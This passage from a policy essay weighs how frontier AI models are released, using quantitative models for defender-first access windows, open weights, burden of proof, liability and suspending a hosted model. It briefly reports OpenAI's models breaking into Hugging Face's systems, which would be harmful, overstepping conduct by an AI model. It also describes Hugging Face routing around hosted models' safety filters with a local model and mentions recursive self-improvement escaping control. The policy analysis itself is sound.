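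The result reverses if attackers are the slower group or get much more out of the model. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, publication adds 0.68 units to the attackers' capability and 0.61 to the defenders'. Publication also gives opportunistic attackers nearly the whole capability at once, since few of them would have found a substitute. A developer that considers only spies and organised crime will therefore underestimate the harm of publishing.

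Withholding a model does not weaken a hostile state that already has an equally capable one. In that case, the restriction is justified only if stopping amateurs and preventing irreversible losses outweighs what defenders lose by waiting.

#### The chance of deploying in time

A defender-first window gives defenders a real head start only if they deploy their protection before the attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Let m be the defenders' yearly rate of deployment, s the attackers' yearly rate of finding a substitute and w the length of the window in years. Both events happen at random at a constant rate, so on average defenders need 1/m years and attackers 1/s. The chance of success is

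m / (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

The first factor is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody finishes the race before the window closes.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Window | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (m = 2.5) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 2 weeks | 9% |
| 5 months (m = 2.5) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 6 months | 60% |
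| 5 months (m = 2.5) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | No end | 72% |
| 2.4 months (m = 5) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 6 months | 80% |
| 2 years (m = 0.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 1 year | 11% |

Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks of early access to GLM-5.3. In the last row, a year-long window achieves almost nothing because defenders are slow and attackers are fast. Extending that window indefinitely wouldn't raise the chance noticeably above 11%.

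Doubling the speed of deployment within a six-month window helps more than removing the time limit. A developer that wants to protect people might therefore do better to pay people to check reports and write patches than to withhold the model for longer.

Glasswing's open-source results suggest that defenders are slower than Commey's baseline assumes. If maintainers patch a quarter of reported flaws in three and a half months, m is about 1, which lowers the chance of success in a six-month window from 60% to 32%. This estimate is rough because it counts reports that never needed a patch, which makes maintainers look too slow, but leaves out the time users take to install patches.

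#### How often each policy wins

In the baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which does slightly better than publishing immediately with safeguards. Commey allowed windows of up to two years and warns against treating a result so close to that limit as a recommendation.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over chosen ranges, and recorded which policy came out best in each. A second set of the same size used wider ranges.

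| Best policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These percentages are shares of cases with assumed inputs. This doesn't mean safeguarded open weights have a 43.6% chance of being the right choice for any real model, because nobody has measured how likely each combination of inputs is. Widening the input ranges alone brought controlled access almost level with safeguarded open weights. Many wins were also narrow. In 118 of the 642 cases where the defender-first window won, it led by less than 0.01 units, while the typical lead across all cases was 0.23 units.

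Which option won depended on the inputs. Controlled access won 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2% when it was in the highest. It also won far less often when open release brought large benefits to ordinary users. Safeguarded open weights won 26.8% of cases when wide participation added little to defence and 60.4% when it added a lot.

Commey assumes that a policy's benefits flow at their full yearly rate from the first day, but hospitals and firms may need years to get much out of a model. At the baseline discount rate of 35% a year, a benefit five years away counts for only 17% of its value. Slower benefits would therefore considerably shrink the advantage of open release, and the case for restricting a model at first is probably stronger than it appears in these results.

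### When a hosted model refuses to help

After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face had to find out what they had done there. It had records of more than 17,000 actions, far too many for staff to read quickly.

Hugging Face first gave the records to leading hosted models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The filters couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen passwords and other secrets in the records inside the company.

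Hugging Face didn't need to be on any list of approved defenders to do this, because Z.ai had published the weights a month earlier. A safeguard that is right for almost every other user can slow down a defender during an attack, while the intruder follows no usage policy.

One incident can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, and nobody has compared how well different models would have done the job. According to SC Media, Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Hugging Face also thinks hosted models should keep their safeguards.

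Commey suggests that a provider could instead offer an emergency mode, limited to one case and fully logged, for incident responders it already knows. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does part of this by letting approved security professionals work without some safeguards. But a bank or hospital would still have to send its attack records to another company, so a private copy of the model, supplied under contract, would suit it better.

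### Who is left out

Anthropic's first partners were mostly large technology and security companies. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, and acknowledged that the first group had included few from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

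That is a sensible way to choose 200 organisations, because a patch from Microsoft protects millions of customers outside Glasswing. This approach does much less for a water company that runs custom software on old machines, or a clinic that can't install a patch without shutting down its scanner. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best tools. The 200 partners are at most about 0.1% of that number.

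Smaller open-source projects can miss out too. *OSS Scanner*, the page for Anthropic's free scanning service, says the company looks for established projects that matter for security. New projects and modified copies of existing ones usually don't qualify. The service is also meant for maintainers who can already keep up with serious reports, which excludes those who are furthest behind. More reports wouldn't help those maintainers much, because they need someone to fix the flaws. Anthropic originally committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million for open-source security groups. Finding flaws is no longer the hard part, so that balance looks wrong, even though partners can also spend the credits on writing patches.

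Selected defenders can also lose their access, as users of Mythos 5 did for two weeks in June. A developer that sells restricted access has a commercial reason to prolong the restriction after it has stopped protecting anyone, a conflict of interest that Commey also points out.

Each new organisation given access is another way for an attacker to reach the model. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of an account. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. With 200,000, the developer should expect about 200 losses a year. Commey's model leaves out such leaks, so it overstates how safe a large defender-first group would be.

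A developer can reduce this risk by giving larger groups weaker or more closely monitored access. Anthropic moved towards a graded system in October, when it merged Glasswing and its verification programme into three access tiers (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

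## Rules for releasing, widening access and suspending

A developer needs some rule for choosing between hosting a model, giving defenders early access and publishing the weights. Some people would let developers release a model unless someone shows that it adds harm. Others would begin with reversible steps and widen access as evidence comes in. A stricter rule would keep a model's weights private once its dangerous abilities pass a set level.

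### Release unless someone shows added harm

Supporters of open models usually begin by arguing that people could use other models instead. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. Hall also cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

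If the substitutes are good enough, a restriction prevents little harm, but people still lose the benefits of access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, while academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Stoica also objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

These arguments are most persuasive against requiring developers to prove a model safe before release. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose tool will never help a criminal, so under that rule a cautious regulator could hold back any capable model indefinitely.

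David Sacks, the Trump adviser who criticised Anthropic over Fable, would rely on lawsuits instead of requiring approval. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told both companies in September that they were free to slow down, but that he wanted them to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

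The six-step method of Kapoor and colleagues gives this rule a test for added harm, although they didn't argue for releasing by default.

### Take reversible steps first

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would put more of the burden on developers. In *Beyond the Binary*, it proposes opening models only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". Most models could still go straight to open release. For a frontier model that crosses a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank vets the scientists who use its medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't expose the weights.

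Giving researchers access to a model in a sandbox is much easier to reverse than letting them download it, because a downloaded copy can leak. A developer that wants to be able to reverse its decision should therefore offer the sandbox first and allow downloads only for work that the sandbox can't support.

The main argument for this approach is that it keeps future options open. The think tank adds that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

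Anthropic now follows a version of this rule for hosted models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until its misuse classifiers improve, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter article *AI*. Anthropic has tied the release to a condition, while Z.ai set a rough date for releasing GLM-5.3's weights. But outsiders can hold a company to a condition only if they can tell when it has been met.

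### Publish no weights above a set level

Several AI companies have some version of a capability limit in their safety frameworks, their policies for testing for dangerous abilities. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the threshold for the company's tests of gpt-oss.

Company leaders now want shared limits that would also cover hosted models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that labs should prove their safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold. Anthropic's chief executive made "pacing the frontier" one of five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Parekh describes it as a set of capability thresholds that would block models from being trained or deployed without matching gains in safety and security.

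The case for a fixed limit is that some losses are too large to risk for the sake of learning from them. If the first serious misuse of a model could start a pandemic, nobody can safely publish the weights to see what happens. A limit that a company sets a year in advance is also harder to bend than a judgement it makes the week before a launch, when customers are waiting. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may be too capable for any safe form of open release.

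A limit a company sets for itself protects people only from that company's models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how well a model can help someone make weapons, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous, but the two companies had no common scale for comparing their models' risks. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own framework.

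It is also hard to judge a model's capabilities in isolation. Foerster told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that runs code and opens files. This is another reason to build a safety margin into tests.

### Two imaginary models

The three rules give different results for different harms. Suppose one model makes convincing fake documents. Fraudsters start using it within days, but banks refund most victims, and checking software can detect the fakes within months. Another model can help a skilled person design a pathogen. Probably nobody will succeed, but a success would cause 5,000 units of permanent harm.

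| Model and form of release | Benefit | Average harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document model, weights published | 36 | 10 | +26 |
| Document model, hosted only | 28 | 5 | +23 |
| Biology model, weights published | 36 | 100 (2% chance of losing 5,000) | −64 |
| Biology model, hosted only | 28 | 5 (0.1% chance of losing 5,000) | +23 |

The developer should publish the document model and keep the biology model hosted. A rule of releasing models unless someone shows added harm would do the opposite if applied literally. The document model's fraud happens quickly and is easy to count, so critics can show it within weeks of a hosted launch, but they can't show a pandemic that hasn't happened. Supporters of the rule could reply that they mean harm greater than the benefits, which gives the right answer for the document model. But they would still publish the biology model unless someone could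 establish a 2% chance of an unprecedented event.

Starting with reversible steps works fairly well for the document model. A few months of hosted access delay some of the benefit, but the developer learns how quickly checking software adapts. For the biology model, whether this approach works depends on what the developer counts as evidence. Hosted access will almost certainly pass without incident whether or not the weights would be dangerous if published, so a developer that widened access because nothing had gone wrong would end up publishing them. The developer needs test results instead, such as whether people with some laboratory training get further with the model than without it.

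A capability limit is the best rule for the biology model, but its result depends on how many such models the tests catch. If they catch four in five, the average result is 0.8 × 23 − 0.2 × 64 = 5.6 units. That is far better than −64, but the loss from the one model in five that the tests miss cancels most of the gain from the other four. The limit should also be specific, for example to pathogens and hacking, because one based on general capability would hold back the document model too and lose 3 units.

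A developer can therefore combine the rules by first testing for abilities that could cause permanent harm and keeping any model above the limit hosted. It can publish a model below the limit if the remaining harms are repairable, and start with hosted access if it doesn't yet know whether they are. This assumes that no rival publishes an equally capable biology model.

### Who has to prove what

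The same numbers can help settle the burden of proof. Let q be the chance that a suspected danger is real, K the benefit lost by keeping a model hosted, and H the extra harm from publishing its weights if the danger is real. The developer should keep the model hosted when

q > K / H

For the biology model, K is 36 − 28 = 8 and H is 100 − 5 = 95, so the threshold is about 8%, and the developer should have to show that the danger is less likely than that. For the document model, H is only 5, which is less than K, so even someone certain of the fraud should accept publication. If publishing added 10 units of fraud instead of 5, critics would need to show that the danger was at least 80% likely.

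The burden of proof should fall on the developer when the possible harm is permanent and much larger than the benefit at stake, and on critics when the harm is small or repairable.

Developers should pay for testing in both cases, because only they have the model before its release. But they need a standard they can meet. As the calculation for quiet windows showed, no developer can watch a model long enough to prove that severe harm will never happen. A regulator can reasonably ask developers to run specified tests and have someone outside the company repeat them.

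#### What lawsuits can do

Sacks's alternative, product liability, works best for fast harms that people can trace to a product. Constantin reports that the European Union will strengthen it from 9 December 2026 by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, so injured people won't have to prove that the software's maker was careless.

Liability gives a developer much less reason to worry about the biology model. If publishing it has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 5,000 units, the expected harm is 100 units. But a company with assets worth 500 units can pay at most 500, so its expected bill is only 10. Victims may also never find out which downloaded model an attacker used.

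Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI law. This standard is easier on developers than strict liability, because victims have to show fault. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk and considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

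### When to suspend a hosted model

A provider that receives a warning about a hosted model can leave it running during the investigation or switch it off. Let p be the chance that the concern is real, h the daily harm if it is, b the daily benefit lost by switching the model off, T the length of the investigation in days, and S the one-time disruption to customers.

Leaving the model on costs phT on average. Switching it off costs bT + S, whether or not the concern turns out to be real. The provider should therefore suspend the model when phT is greater than bT + S, or

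p > (bT + S) / (hT)

With b = 1, h = 50 and S = 10, the thresholds are:

| Length of the investigation | Suspend if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 22% |
| 2 days | 12% |
| 7 days | 4.9% |
| 18 days | 3.1% |

A longer investigation lowers the threshold because the disruption happens only once, while the suspension prevents possible harm every day. The threshold never falls below b/h, which is 2% here. The lower threshold doesn't justify investigating slowly, because each extra day without the model means losing another unit of benefit.

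Once the model is off, the provider has already incurred S, so it should keep the model off while p is above about 2%. A 5% chance of a real problem is too low to start a two-day suspension but high enough to continue one. A provider that switched a model off when p was 12% and has since found mildly reassuring evidence may therefore be right to wait for more.

#### Lost and postponed benefits

The daily loss b should include only benefits that people lose permanently. A scientist who runs an analysis three days late usually gets the same result, while a doctor who needs a translation during an emergency can't wait. If users can make up three quarters of the missed benefit later, b falls from 1 to 0.25, and the threshold for an 18-day investigation drops from 3.1% to 1.6%.

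A good fallback has a similar effect. If an older model does 80% of the work, b falls to 0.2. If customers can also switch to it easily, S might fall from 10 to 4. Together, these changes would lower the two-day threshold from 12% to 4.4%, so a provider with a fallback ready can act on weaker warnings. If there is no fallback, the formula may understate the loss from a long suspension, because unfinished work piles up, as it did for the insurer in the earlier example.

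The daily harm h should likewise include only harm that the suspension would prevent. In the Fable dispute, Anthropic and the US government disagreed mainly about h. If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, h was close to zero and no value of p could have justified the suspension.

#### What the formula leaves out

Providers usually have options between leaving a model fully available and suspending it. Suppose that a cap on requests prevents half the harm, loses a tenth of the daily benefit and causes 1 unit of disruption. For a two-day investigation, the cap is worth imposing if p is above 2.4%. Full suspension is better than the cap only if p is above 21.6%, whereas the threshold for suspension was 12% when it was the only option. Providers that can restrict a model in small steps should therefore act earlier but suspend it less often.

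The formula also treats a steady loss of 50 units a day the same as a 1% daily chance of losing 5,000, because the averages are equal. Unlike a week of fraud, which a company can remedy by refunding customers, a pandemic can't be undone. Anyone who puts extra weight on avoiding permanent losses should suspend at a lower probability than the formula gives.

Frequent suspensions have the opposite effect. If a provider suspends a model over concerns that are only 3% likely to be real, about 97% of suspensions will be unnecessary. Each one gives customers another reason not to build on the model, which delays the slow benefits. If the lost trust does 20 units of harm each time, S rises from 10 to 30, and the threshold rises from 12% to 32% for a two-day investigation and from 3.1% to 5.3% for an 18-day one.

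Nobody will know these numbers precisely during an emergency, but a provider can estimate b, h and S for each model in advance, so that its staff have to argue only about p when a warning arrives.

### Who should decide

Developers know their models best, but they receive revenue soon after a release while other people bear much of the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI more acute.

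Companies that give their weights away have commercial motives too. *Beyond the Binary* points out that they may want to turn a rival's product into a cheap commodity, or raise demand for something else they sell.

Investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares jumped on 30 November after it announced its delays (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). They rose about 8% in early trading, a week after falling below their IPO price (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). But one morning's trading can't show whether investors would tolerate a delay that lost customers to a competitor.

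Governments have biases too, even though they don't earn revenue from a release. Like drug regulators, they can expect more blame for visible victims than for benefits that never arrive. They can also be slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

It makes sense for the rules to depend on how easily a decision can be reversed. A provider should be free to suspend its own model at once, since a mistaken suspension does little harm if it is short. It can also decide alone on most hosted releases. Somebody who gains nothing from the launch should have to agree before the provider publishes weights with dangerous capabilities near the limit. A government may need to order a suspension within hours, but the order should lapse after a few days unless officials show their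 evidence to a court or an independent panel. This would let officials act on a weak warning without letting that warning alone keep a model offline for weeks.

### Amodei's proposed wait

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days between training a significantly more capable frontier model and using it to improve the next one. The wait would not delay releasing the model to customers or publishing its weights. Another part of the plan could, because it would require testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block releases and training.

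The aim is to keep recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance, from getting out of control. Amodei thinks models can't yet do this but may be able to soon. The danger could begin inside the company before any release, so rules about releases would come too late to stop it.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own models, as an experiment. During that time it can still use a new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

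If a company trained such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of the cycle and a 90-day wait about half. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. To learn much from the wait, the company would have to actively test the model, because even 90 days of watching without seeing a problem would rule out only problems that happen more than about once a month.

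The Straits Times sees the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of investor pressure. Competition gives the company another reason to wait less than he recommends. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day wait would be more than twice as long. Any company that waited alone would fall behind, which is a good argument for a law that binds every leading company.

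### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, while companies that make many small custom models can't. In the opinion column *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) made the related charge that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly.

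Fixed costs do generally weigh more on small companies. A $10 million audit would cost 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $50 million. However, Parekh reports that Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of small custom models would be exempt. The waiting period would also be an odd way to protect a leading company, since it would give competitors time to catch up. Mandatory audits could more plausibly lead to regulatory capture, especially if the largest labs help write the tests.

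Exempting small models is also risky. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customise. If lawmakers cover those models, Sacks's objection becomes much stronger, but if they don't, a dangerous model could be exempt because its developer is small.

Lawmakers could reduce both problems by basing the duties on a model's tested abilities instead of its developer's size, and by having the government choose the testers and pay for small developers' tests. A start-up that adapts a model to read invoices would then need only a cheap initial check, while one that adapts a model to design viruses would face the same tests as Anthropic.
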